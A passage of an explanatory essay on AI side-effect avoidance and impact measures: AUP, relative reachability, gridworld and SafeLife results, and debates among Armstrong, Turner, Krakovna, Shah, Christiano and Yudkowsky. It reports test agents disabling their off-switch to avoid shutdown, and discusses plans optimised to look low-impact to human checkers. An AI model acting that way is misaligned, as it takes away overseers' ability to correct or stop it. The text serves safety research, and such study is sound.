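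Turner and colleagues were particularly concerned about shutdown. Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if it stays on and 0 if someone switches it off, and it is 95 per cent sure that somebody is about to switch it off. The expected value of each goal is then 0.05. Disabling the switch would raise this to 1, a gain of 0.95 per goal. If only losses were penalised, the agent could disable the switch without penalty. AUP penalises gains too, and the penalty here is very large because the total gain is 19 times the total expected value without it. AUP doesn't give the agent a reason to shut itself down either, since it would also penalise the resulting fall from 0.05 to 0 for each goal.

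But AUP also discourages welcome gains. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising both gains and losses can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalising losses alone does. An agent that designed a better battery would become more capable at many tasks, and the formula alone would penalise this just as it would penalise hoarding power.

### Tests in small gridworlds

The early experiments used gridworlds, which are small puzzles on a board of squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 rounds per puzzle and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. In the box puzzle, they scaled performance so that the safe route scored 1 and pushing the box into the corner scored 0. Agents without a penalty scored 0, as did agents with a penalty for irreversibility, whichever baseline they used. Agents with relative reachability or a version of AUP scored close to 1.

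To set the penalty strength μ, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best performance score. That score included the side effect, which the agent's reward left out. So the experiment shows that a suitable penalty strength exists, but not that designers could find it without already knowing which effects are bad. The agents also used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if they did nothing.

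Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random reward to every state. In four of the gridworlds, the agent had to reach a goal square without causing a specific side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. In one of these, the agent could reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best result was to leave the task unfinished. The fifth gridworld rewarded the agent for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt and tested whether it then put the vase back. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

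| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "losses only" row supports the argument about shutdown, because the agent disabled the switch when it wasn't penalised for gains. Relative reachability failed the shutdown test for the same reason, and it failed the vase test because of its baseline. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also counted gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for using goals instead of states.

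The version without planning failed because shutdown comes after a delay. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is still running, and future points shrink by a factor of 0.996 per step. If the agent disables the switch now, the goal is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so the goal is worth 249 points. The difference is only 1, so the agent receives a very small penalty for a decision that saves it from shutdown. The planning version assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing for several more steps, by which time it can no longer disable the switch, so the difference is about 250.

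Oddly, the agent is also penalised for succeeding. Reaching the goal square ends the round, so the agent can no longer earn anything for its auxiliary goals. This loss equals the total it started with, which makes the penalty exactly 1. Finishing the task is worth 1 point, so the agent earns 1 − μ by finishing and never finishes if μ is above 1. Turner and colleagues set μ to 0.67.

Turner and his colleagues were most surprised by how few auxiliary goals the agent needed. They reasoned that if an agent's ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to its ability to achieve others, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't wedge the crate in a corner". In the crate puzzle, five random goals were enough. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still describes it as surprising that random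 auxiliary goals make an agent behave conservatively.

### Side effects as obstacles to later tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues gave relative reachability a more natural justification in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their agent therefore gets a bonus for remaining able to carry out a future task it doesn't yet know. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all are equally likely.

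On its own, the bonus encourages the agent to protect its options from people. In one test it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner could eat it, because a later task might involve the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prevented this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that had done nothing so far. The bonus for a task became γ^max(n, n′), where n is the number of moves the agent needs to complete it and n′ is the number the imaginary agent needs.

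For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and n′ is 10. If the agent also needs ten moves, it gets 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If a side effect means it needs twelve, it gets about 0.28. If it needs only eight, it still gets 0.35, so it gains nothing by making the task easier. The shortfall of 0.07 when it needs twelve moves equals the loss that relative reachability would assign to that state. In worlds without chance events, the two methods give the agent the same incentives.

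The tests included two harder puzzles, in which boxes blocked the way to coins and the agent could save time by shoving the boxes against walls. The table gives the average number of side effects per round after training.

| Method | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
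| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it loses the whole reversibility bonus by doing its job and has no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task agent has a reason to be careful because some later tasks involve moving the boxes.

Krakovna and colleagues also found a better way to set the weight of the bonus, which designers can use without knowing any side effects in advance. They chose the largest weight at which the agent still earned the full score for its task, or at least 90 per cent of it with the neural network. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three boxes but failed to prevent about a third of the side effects.

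### AUP in a larger game

SafeLife, the game that Wainwright and Eckersley built as a safety benchmark, is a much harder test. Its levels have billions of possible states, some levels change at random, and the agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP to SafeLife. Giving every state a random reward was no longer practical, because the agent could not have learned to pursue those rewards.

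The researchers first let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps. They used what it saw to train a network that compresses each view of the game into a single number, and that number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to make the number large. For the remaining 3.9 million steps it trained on the real task, with an AUP penalty whose strength rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The agent was never given the information that the side-effect score counts damage to green cells.

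The table compares the results with those of an agent that used the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Points | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells spread at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The game's designers had speculated that avoiding side effects would necessarily reduce performance. Turner and colleagues accept that this may be true for a perfect agent, but in two of the four tasks their own agent scored more points with the penalty than without it.

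A crude alternative to AUP penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting condition. It caused fewer side effects than AUP in the red-cell task and in the building task with more green cells, though it earned fewer points. Where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, keeping every cell unchanged is a good way to protect the green ones. When yellow cells spread at random, the crude agent wandered about and usually earned no points, so AUP's advantage is clearest where the world changes by itself.

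The size of the benefit varied. In a separate set of runs on the easiest building task, the same AUP settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 per cent. Turner and colleagues found that results depended on which random levels the agent trained on. The main comparison tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on, but AUP still had the lower side-effect score when every round used a new level. Raising μ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

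The reason AUP worked is less clear. The argument for it is that a set of many auxiliary goals will cover the one that matters, yet in SafeLife a single auxiliary goal did well, while sets of four or eight did poorly. Turner and colleagues suspect that wrecking a pattern makes nearly every goal harder to achieve, so one goal is enough. Alternatively, they suggest that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards good play, since the agent learned faster once the penalty was in force. If so, part of AUP's success did not come from preserving options.

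### What has and has not scaled up

Turner and colleagues left open how AUP would perform when an agent can see only part of its surroundings, as is normal for a robot in a street or a program on the internet. Five years later, Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, wrote that impact measures were still limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. They require someone to observe the state of the environment, which is impractical when the environment is complex and open-ended, and Osogami found little research on avoiding this requirement. He proposes limiting how many actions an AI may take in a row without supervision, because actions are easier to observe than states. AUP can handle the billions of states in SafeLife, so the number of states is not the only obstacle. But SafeLife has fixed rules, a clear "do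 nothing" action and a score for side effects, all of which most real settings lack.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted part of AUP for AI agents based on language models. They kept the form of its penalty but replaced the attainable values with scores that weaker AI models give to each proposed action. They did so because the original method requires the agent to compute the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose μ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The new penalty measures how differently the weaker models rate an action and a cautious alternative, so it is no longer a measure of the agent's options.

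Turner has withdrawn some of his early claims about AUP. When he first presented it, he argued that it met a long list of criteria, including that an impact measure should be value-agnostic and should work however one describes the world. In July 2020 he added a note to the list that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures. At the end of a later series on the subject, he gave a 65 per cent chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, with AIs less capable than people. He gave only a 25 per cent chance that there is a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe.

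In another later note, Turner rejects an assumption behind all the methods in this family, that an agent's reward specifies its goal. He now thinks that rewards during training strengthen or weaken whatever produced the agent's behaviour, and that they need not become something the agent wants. If he is right, an AUP penalty would train cautious habits. The SafeLife agents did acquire such habits, but an agent trained this way might not weigh its effects on other goals in situations unlike those it trained on.

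## The view that neutrality cannot be defined without human values

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed using billions of variables to define low impact with very little information about what people want. Armstrong later concluded that such attempts can't succeed. He argues that people call a change "large" or "dangerous" because of what they care about, so a measure that leaves this out will pick out the wrong changes. He bases this conclusion mainly on his many failed attempts to find a working definition, and doesn't claim a full formal proof.

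### A shift in the planets' orbits

In 2021 Armstrong discussed a task that Yudkowsky had suggested as a test for a powerful AI. The AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else of consequence. Making such strawberries was far beyond human technology, so the AI would probably have to order supplies and build equipment, and couldn't avoid affecting the world.

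Suppose the AI works out that its activity has left the Earth slightly unbalanced in one direction, and that this will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, this is a far larger change than killing everyone, because the Earth is roughly 15 trillion times as heavy as all the people on it. If impact were mass multiplied by distance, moving the Earth one millimetre would count as much as carrying every human being 15 million kilometres.

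An AI that used such a measure might even cause human extinction, rather than just overlook it. If the easiest way to rebalance the Earth killed everybody, the rebalancing would still reduce the AI's total impact.

Designers could address what Naiff and Goel call the orbit imbalance problem by leaving distant orbits out of the measure, but they would have to decide that lives matter more than orbits, and they cannot derive that judgement from a physical quantity. Naiff and Goel consider whether a natural rule could pick out the right features instead, such as counting only objects big enough to see. That rule fails because it would still count planets.

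Armstrong adds a choice that the AI would face even if it ignored the planets. It might make the strawberries with a machine that can build almost anything, and it would then have to decide who, if anyone, should have access to the machine afterwards. It's hard to say which option would be the smaller change without saying what one hopes or fears people would do with the machine.

Armstrong also lists chaotic changes in the weather among the large effects to which people are indifferent. One reader objected that people leave the weather to chance only because they can't control it, and would care very much about steering a hurricane away from a city. Armstrong replied that they would still be mostly indifferent if the weather kept its usual features but arrived six days early or late. Lindner and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent that alters the weather by moving around, which usually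 doesn't matter, from one that causes a hurricane. Physical size explains only part of that difference, because people care more about a hurricane over a city than an equally large one over open ocean.

The recent paper *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* measures how bad an outcome is by the designer's own preferences, using two reference values. The first is the value of the future if nobody deploys the AI, and the second is the value of a very simple course of events unconnected with what the designer wants, such as one in which the world takes a random state at each moment. Suppose the designer values the future without the AI at 100 and the unconnected one at 0. A robot that knocks over a vase might lower the value to 99.99, which is harmful but not catastrophic. An AI that lowers it to 10 has undone 90 per cent of what made the world good for the designer. Shifting the planets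 without affecting anyone would leave the value at 100, however much mass moved.

### The bucket of water

The orbit example concerns a vast change that hardly matters. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) uses a small change that may matter to challenge measures based on keeping options open. A robot has to cross a shallow pool. At the edge stands a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people wanted the water for.

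| What is in the bucket | What people would want back | Can the robot restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water | About the same amount of water | Yes, by dipping the bucket in the pool |
| Water prepared for an industrial process | The same balance of salts | Only with a lot of work |
| The last bath a woman's husband took before he died | The same water | No |

The kick and the splash are the same in each case. Armstrong points out that almost every action is irreversible if one looks closely enough, and that people call an action reversible when they can get back to a state close enough for their purposes.

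Turner replied that an AUP agent would walk around the bucket, since kicking it would disturb many auxiliary goals and leaving it alone carries no risk. That resolves the pool example, but Armstrong wants a rule that also works when kicking the bucket is worth it. A robot that avoids everything that could be a grave loss by some standard will never do anything.

Krakovna suggested that the penalty strength, μ, could handle part of this. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, its designers can set a low μ so that it will kick the bucket. The low μ reflects how much the task matters but not what is in the bucket, so the robot would kick the widow's bucket as readily as any other.

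Two other readers looked for a difference that a measure could detect without information about values. Michael Cohen pointed out that the industrial water is expensive to replace. Spilling it therefore sets back any auxiliary goal that could use the water more than spilling ordinary water would, so AUP would penalise it more heavily. Donald Hobson imagined that the water is meant for a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salts are wrong. The buckets may look alike, but an explosion releases a great deal of energy, which a measure could take into account.

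These answers work well for the industrial water, because its importance shows up in costs and consequences, but they don't work for the widow's bath water. A refill from the pool would serve nearly every other purpose just as well, and spilling the bath water wouldn't cause an explosion. Her bucket is different because she is attached to what's in it.

People also disagree about how to repair harm. *Reversible changes* does not address this, but *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives some evidence of it. The researchers collected 1,130 judgements of plans for recovering from harm caused by an agent operating a computer. Agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute the low agreement to real differences in how people weigh speed, thoroughness and the agent's autonomy. The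 judgements were about which repair people preferred, so they don't show that people disagree as much about whether something was harmed.

### Some standard will condemn any act

Armstrong's most general argument is that no useful act can have a low impact by every possible standard. For any useful act that people would consider low-impact, one can invent a utility function by which that act is the worst thing the AI could have done, for example one that equals minus a billion if the AI does it and zero otherwise.

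*Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019) uses a joke to argue that neutrality cannot be defined without human values. Some scientists announce a low-impact AI with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the scientists can never remember which. Everybody agrees that an AI that might start a nuclear war isn't low-impact. But under a utility function that assigns a huge negative value to a yellow light coming on in that room during that hour, the war is the low-impact option.

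Turner's first response was that this proves too much. By the same reasoning, no AI could be friendly, since whatever a friendly AI does, some utility function ranks it as the worst possible act. Armstrong answered that he had only ever meant friendly *to us*. Turner said the same was true of low impact, and that an AI's behaviour only has to be low impact according to the vast majority of reasonable utility functions, not ones contrived to cause trouble. Armstrong replied that, in his experience, designers need some of their own values to define "reasonable".

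So far, Armstrong has shown that designers can't use *all* utility functions. If the penalty is the largest change in any of them, every act gets an enormous penalty. Averaging doesn't help, because for each function that assigns low utility to turning on the yellow light, another assigns low utility to leaving it off. Designers therefore have to select among functions, but it doesn't follow that they must select by human values. They might prefer simple functions, for example, or functions that an agent could pursue.

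Turner thinks an extremely broad selection of reward functions would work. His examples include one that rewards the AI for staying switched on and another that rewards it for each blue pixel it observes. Nobody cares about blue pixels, but power would help an agent see more of them, so even this function would register a takeover.

He also distinguishes a change in utility from a change in *attainable* utility. An hour of yellow light is a disaster according to the contrived function, but afterwards the AI can keep the light off as well as before. AUP measures only how well the AI could pursue each goal from now on, so including the contrived function would add little to the penalty for the light. A nuclear war, by contrast, would make the AI less able to pursue almost any goal.

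This is a good reply if the measure is meant to prevent catastrophes, but it's much weaker as an account of neutral effects. Functions based on blue pixels or staying switched on give an AI no information about the bath water. Armstrong noted that some randomly chosen functions may depend on the exact contents of the bucket and others may not, so the robot may guard a bucket nobody wants or kick one that somebody treasures. To avoid both mistakes, designers have to include functions that cover what people care about and leave out those that would protect everything else.

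Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that arguments about every possible function matter much in practice. He compared them to "no-free-lunch" theorems, which prove that no single method works in all cases. Researchers on programming languages face such limits all the time and still get decent results in most cases. He suggested that an AI with sensible concepts would probably not treat a horror of yellow lights as a reasonable goal. He agreed that designers would have to define the right functions if they wanted less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Armstrong replied that this was his point, because someone has to supply the standard that makes the yellow-light function unreasonable.

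### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

In March 2019, Shah wrote that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (it doesn't depend on human values), safe (it prevents every catastrophe) and useful (the AI can still do useful things) all at once. His example of a measure that is objective and safe but useless is a penalty of 2 on everything except doing nothing, when the task is worth at most 1. Removing the penalty would make the measure objective and useful but unsafe.

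His argument that an objective measure can't be both safe and useful relies on the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though the program and its immediate physical effects would have been the same. A measure with no information about values would have to permit AlphaGo in both that world and ours, or forbid it in both.

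Turner answered that a low-impact AI could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for instance by shutting it off. That wouldn't satisfy someone whose goal was *never once* to lose to a machine, but he thinks human goals aren't like that. Shah accepted that the example was a bit extreme. Even so, Turner's answer relies on a fact about what people want, though a very general one. The example shows that no objective measure can be right for every imaginable population, but a made-up population can't settle whether a measure could be right for actual people without using such facts.

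Turner therefore asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and said he had yet to see one. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned whether the size of the impact was the right thing to look for. In his default bad scenario, increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and faster, until people must rely on AI for everything and can no longer choose where they are going. But people would also want AI to help them manage a fast-changing world, and that help would change the world a great deal too. Christiano couldn't see in what sense the terrible version involves more objective impact than the intended one. His scenario doesn't exactly meet Turner's request, since its impact is high, but it casts doubt on using the amount of change to distinguish terrible outcomes from intended ones.

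AUP may also be less objective than its formula suggests. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the robot predicts that the widow will switch it off if it spills the bath water. Spilling the water would then make the robot less able to achieve that goal, so AUP would penalise the spill. Turner called this a moderate awareness of values through people's approval. This awareness might protect the bucket if the widow is likely to find out, but it gives much less protection against harms that nobody notices. Shah responded that if this effect is strong, AUP is really a way of learning values. AUP becomes less value-agnostic as it relies more on people's approval.

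Shah presents his claim about the three properties as a belief. He told Turner, "I certainly haven't proven this claim", and added that his argument wasn't strong enough to convince everyone. Turner warned against calling something impossible because nobody yet knows how to do it, and said he had spent only two months on AUP. He later called Shah's three properties "about right" as a list of what an impact measure should achieve, but that doesn't mean he agreed that they conflict.

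### Heat and air

In 2019, Krakovna's greatest concern about impact measures was that heat and air molecules would dominate a value-agnostic measure. An ordinary room contains around a billion billion billion air molecules and perhaps one vase. If designers choose goals at random from everything that could be true of the room, nearly all of them will be about the air, and AUP will reward the AI for preserving particular arrangements of molecules. Armstrong made the same complaint about tests with vases, asking why an AI should preserve the vases but not the convection currents.

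This makes the gridworld results less impressive than they seem. Five random goals were enough to protect the crate, but the designer had already left out things like the air. The world consisted of little more than an agent, some walls and a crate, so a random goal had a good chance of involving the crate. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* warns that a model's assumptions can hide a choice of values in this way.

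Turner replies that a real AUP agent would define its auxiliary goals over what it observes, so nobody has to think about molecules. Krakovna agrees that limited perception would help, but some things that matter to people, such as a poisonous gas, are also hard to perceive. Designers who give the AI a sensor for the gas but none for harmless air currents have used their values to decide what it perceives.

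By 2021 she was fairly sure of the conclusion. She said on AXRP that an impact measure that is both value-agnostic and useful is "probably not possible", and credited the point to Shah. She was unsure about the bucket example but agreed with what it was meant to show. She also thinks it isn't very important for a measure to be value-agnostic. Designers can put information about preferences into the way the AI describes the world, or into the weights on different options. Keeping impact as a separate part of the reward might still be worthwhile, because people could inspect it on its own.

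Lindner and colleagues also conclude that the existing measures need some notion of value, and they point out that without one, an impact penalty can discourage beneficial side effects. If the AI in their chemical plant example found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, the penalty would discourage it from doing so. AUP lets designers express what they value by choosing auxiliary goals. But those goals would have to cover every situation the AI might meet, and designers could get them wrong just as they get ordinary rewards wrong.

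### How much follows from needing some values

The examples of the orbits, the bucket and the air all support the conclusion that an AI needs *some* information about what people care about to recognise neutral effects. Armstrong claimed only this in 2019, when he wrote that low impact requires "some but not all" of human preferences. When Krakovna said that a measure only had to need less information than learning human values in general, Armstrong replied that they fully agreed.

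In 2021 Armstrong went further and argued that a superintelligent AI can be made safe only by aiming at human values from the start. He rejected the alternative plan of first finding out how to get a powerful AI to do anything safely and then directing it towards human values. A powerful AI affects so much that each of its decisions trades some effects against others, and it will meet situations unlike any that people have judged. It therefore needs a good understanding of human values and a reasonable way to extend them. When another researcher suggested that an AI could make a cup of tea without destroying the world, Armstrong agreed, but said that it would need to know so many human preferences to judge the acceptable trade-offs that it might as well be fully aligned.

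Shah agreed that "dangerous" and "large" depend on human values, and that any realistic safe AI will contain some information about them, but he didn't accept that designers must build in *all* of human values. He called the conclusion that a safe AI will contain some such information very weak. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already contained a great deal of knowledge about human values, possibly more than he had himself, and designers would have to try hard to keep such knowledge out. He wanted the AI to behave like a well-motivated person working for someone else. A good personal assistant has to know a fair amount about what the employer wants, but doesn't need an answer to every exotic question in moral philosophy.

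Armstrong tested this with an AI that knows its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, when either would take the world into unknown territory. Shah said the AI should explain the consequences of each design and ask the person which they want, as the assistant would. If the person's answer depends on the order of the questions, the AI can ask how they want the questions presented. The person then decides using their own values, and the AI needs to know only enough about those values to recognise when to ask. The fourth view is about whether an AI could learn that much.

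Wei Dai, another participant, described a case where asking may not be enough. Someone threatens to create a vast amount of simulated suffering unless you hand over most of your resources. If you don't know how much simulated suffering matters compared with other things, you are easier to threaten, and an AI that asks you what to do will get an uncertain answer. Shah conceded that full knowledge of human values could prevent significant risks here that would remain with an AI that merely tries to do what you want. He still thought such problems less urgent than getting an AI to try to do what people want.

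Armstrong's step from needing some human values to needing all of them therefore works only if a powerful AI will often face choices it can neither avoid nor refer to anyone. His examples help us imagine such choices, but they don't show how common they would be. Shah's reply also has a gap, because an AI can know what people value without acting on it. GPT-3's knowledge would protect the widow's bucket only if designers found a way to make the impact penalty depend on that knowledge.

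## The view that an AI can learn or ask which effects are neutral

On the fourth view, designers can connect what an AI has learned about people directly to what it does. Before the AI changes something, it predicts whether people would object. If it predicts that they might, it leaves the thing alone or asks. Designers don't have to write a formula for impact, because the AI learns which changes matter the same way it learns other facts about people.

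This test doesn't separate neutral effects from good ones, since people object to neither, but that is an advantage for safety. An impact penalty can penalise an AI when the patients it cured notice their recovery, even though nobody would object to that.

### Christiano's argument for prediction

Christiano argued for this approach in an exchange with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's article about low impact. In the article, Yudkowsky compared a low-impact AI with one that had learned exactly which parts of the world to leave alone, and warned that a single omission could be catastrophic. Christiano called this a straw alternative and said a more realistic AI would avoid changing a variable if it predicted that a person, when asked, would call the change problematic. The designers would then need to give the AI enough information to predict people's answers, but not a rule for every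 case.

Such an AI might predict badly. Christiano expected that it would then be unsure about many variables, but could still behave well if it took this uncertainty into account.

He also argued that an AI that learns in this way should do at least as well as one with an impact measure. Suppose an AI can learn which changes are big but not which are important, because importance depends on complicated human values. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, the AI can estimate that each big change has a 1 per cent chance of being important. A reasonable learner should predict at least as well as this crude rule, because it could use the rule itself. Anything else it learns about people will improve its predictions.

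Suppose that an important change does people 1,000 points of harm and that making some big change would save 5 points' worth of work. If the big change has a 1 per cent chance of being important, its expected harm is 10 points, so the AI avoids it, just as it would under an impact penalty. Now suppose the AI learns that big changes to the shapes of clouds are important only once in 100,000 cases. Their expected harm falls to 0.01 points, so the AI no longer has reason to avoid them, whereas a penalty based only on size would still apply.

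Christiano had practical reasons too. Machine learning had a better record than attempts to work things out by hand, and a learned predictor would fit into existing AI systems more easily. He also doubted that low impact had a clean theoretical definition, partly because of the problems Yudkowsky described in his article.

The weak point is the phrase "at least as well", because a learner that predicts better on average may still do worse on the unusual plans that matter most. Christiano himself raised the possibility that the AI might find another way to predict objections that scores higher in simple environments but works less well elsewhere. He had in mind a change from a weak AI with dumb plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, some of which might be optimised to *look* low-impact.

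### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't meant a fixed list. He worried that designers would fail to teach an AI the whole category of things to avoid, even if it could extend the category beyond its examples. He said he would worry much less if an AI could easily learn a simple concept that covered everything a powerful AI shouldn't do. The concept would also have to permit the large, useful acts for which people might build such an AI, and to hold up when the AI searched hard for exceptions.

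His main objection was that designers wouldn't know what the AI had learned. A neural network that recognises pictures can work well for years and then mistake a certain pattern of static for an object. Similarly, an AI trained to flag dangerous plans might have learned a peculiar rule that happened to give the right answers in training. The rule could fail the next time the AI gained new options, especially as the AI's planning would tend to find whatever dangerous plans the rule failed to flag. If low impact has a core that people can understand, designers could check in advance how it would apply to the new options.

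Yudkowsky also thought the first powerful AIs would be limited in some ways, so designers shouldn't assume these AIs could learn anything learnable. He concluded that nobody could safely build a powerful AI they understood so poorly.

Asking people is also limited by their time. Yudkowsky imagined a team of 10 checkers who together can do 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones a day without getting sloppy. If the AI notices a catastrophic effect but ranks it 1,000th among possible problems, the team won't reach it until the third day. Yudkowsky thought the team would miss it if the AI was allowed to do anything at all.

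A predictor doesn't have to be very bad to produce a list that long. Suppose a plan has 100,000 foreseeable effects, one of them a disaster, and the AI wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The checkers then have to review about 1,000 false alarms. Yudkowsky expected something like this from any procedure strict enough to catch disasters, because the AI wouldn't know enough to tell real problems from false ones. He thought Christiano expected a few obvious things to check.

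Arbital's article includes a compromise in which the AI uses an impact measure to choose which effects to ask about. It ranks a plan's effects by size and reports every large one to the operators, who judge whether it matters. The measure then doesn't have to distinguish good effects from bad, but it does have to rank the important ones near the top, and it would rank the widow's bath water far down.

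How serious these objections are depends on how much an AI can learn from the information people can realistically provide. Researchers have tried several sources of this information, at first in very small artificial worlds.

### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

The easiest source to learn from is the way people have left their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* uses this idea in a method called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. The robot considers what people might have wanted, works out how they would probably have behaved in each case, and checks which behaviour would have led to the room it sees.

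Suppose the robot in the room with the vase knows that a woman called Alice has already crossed the room once. As before, the path through the vase takes four steps and the path around it takes six, and each step loses one point. The method assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of a path is proportional to e^(reward), where e is about 2.718. The table compares two things Alice might want.

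| What Alice wants | Reward for going through | Reward for going round | Chance that the vase survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| To cross quickly | −4 | −6 | 12% |
| To cross quickly, with 5 points lost for a broken vase | −9 | −6 | 95% |

The robot arrives and finds the vase intact, which is about eight times as likely if Alice cares about it as if she doesn't. If the robot initially thought she was equally likely to care or not, it should now be 89 per cent sure that she cares. If she had crossed the room twice, it should be 98 per cent sure. The robot can therefore infer that it should go round the vase without being told.

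The full method considers many more possibilities. It describes the room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and gives each feature a weight for how much Alice likes or dislikes it. For any set of weights,

P(room | weights) = Σ P(history | weights),

where the sum covers every history that ends with the room as the robot found it. The method looks for the weights that make this probability as high as possible. It then adds them to the reward for the robot's own task.

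The state of a room is evidence of what people want only if the room would look different had they wanted something else. If a carpet looks the same after someone has walked on it, its condition is no evidence of whether people mind it being walked on. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet on a shortcut that is still pristine. A robot that finds it can reasonably infer that people have deliberately kept off the carpet, and that the robot should too.

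*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* tested its method in five small gridworlds. In the first, the robot had to reach a door without breaking a vase. The second added a toy train that moved around a track and broke if the robot stepped on it. In the third, the robot received no task, but there were two apples in a basket near some apple trees.

The fourth room had a train that would stop unless someone gave it a new battery. One of the two original batteries was gone, and the train was still running. The researchers tried this room twice, rewarding the robot for reaching the door both times but for keeping the train running only once. In the fifth room, the vase was on the robot's route but far from Alice's. The table shows which methods did what Alice wanted.

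| Method | Vase | Train | Apples | Battery, full reward | Battery, door only | Distant vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty for any change | Yes | No | No | If penalty is small | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | If penalty is small | No | Yes |
| Preferences from the room | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

When it was penalised for any change, the robot immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in one place. The method that learned from the room gave no weight to the train's position, since nothing suggested that Alice cared where it was.

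The battery room is the best test of whether a robot can recognise a harmless side effect. Using up a battery is irreversible, so relative reachability penalises it. The learning method inferred from the missing battery that Alice was happy to use one up to keep the train going. It also wrongly concluded that she disliked having batteries around, because this would explain the room almost as well. The mistake did no harm here, but it might in a house where someone was saving batteries for a power cut.

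In the room with the distant vase, Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it. Its survival was therefore no evidence that she cared, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered starting points from which her shortest route would have gone through the vase. This made the intact vase evidence that she cared about it.

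The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it overestimates the time, it becomes more careful with the vase, because the vase seems to have survived for longer. But it becomes worse at inferring tasks, because collecting only two apples in 100 steps suggests that Alice isn't very interested in apples.

In these tests, the robot had a lot of help from a complete model of its world and features the researchers had chosen by hand. Without such a model, a robot would find it hard to tell what people have done from what would have happened anyway. If it didn't know that leaves fall by themselves, it might conclude that somebody had scattered them over the lawn on purpose. The choice of features also brings in some of the designers' values.

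*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of this help. Its method learned its own features and learned to simulate people's actions backwards in time. It could reproduce a skill in a simulated robot after seeing a single state from a robot already performing that skill perfectly. This made the idea workable outside gridworlds, but the test was about learning what to do rather than which side effects to avoid. The state of a home also reflects many people's half-finished plans, not one perfectly performed skill.

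A robot that looked for signs of human effort would also fail to learn about preferences that nobody has ever had to act on. For example, people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so the robot wouldn't learn that they want it. The researchers thought this limit had little relevance to household robots but might become important for more capable systems. An AI that can alter the atmosphere needs to know about such preferences.

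### Learning from corrections and demonstrations

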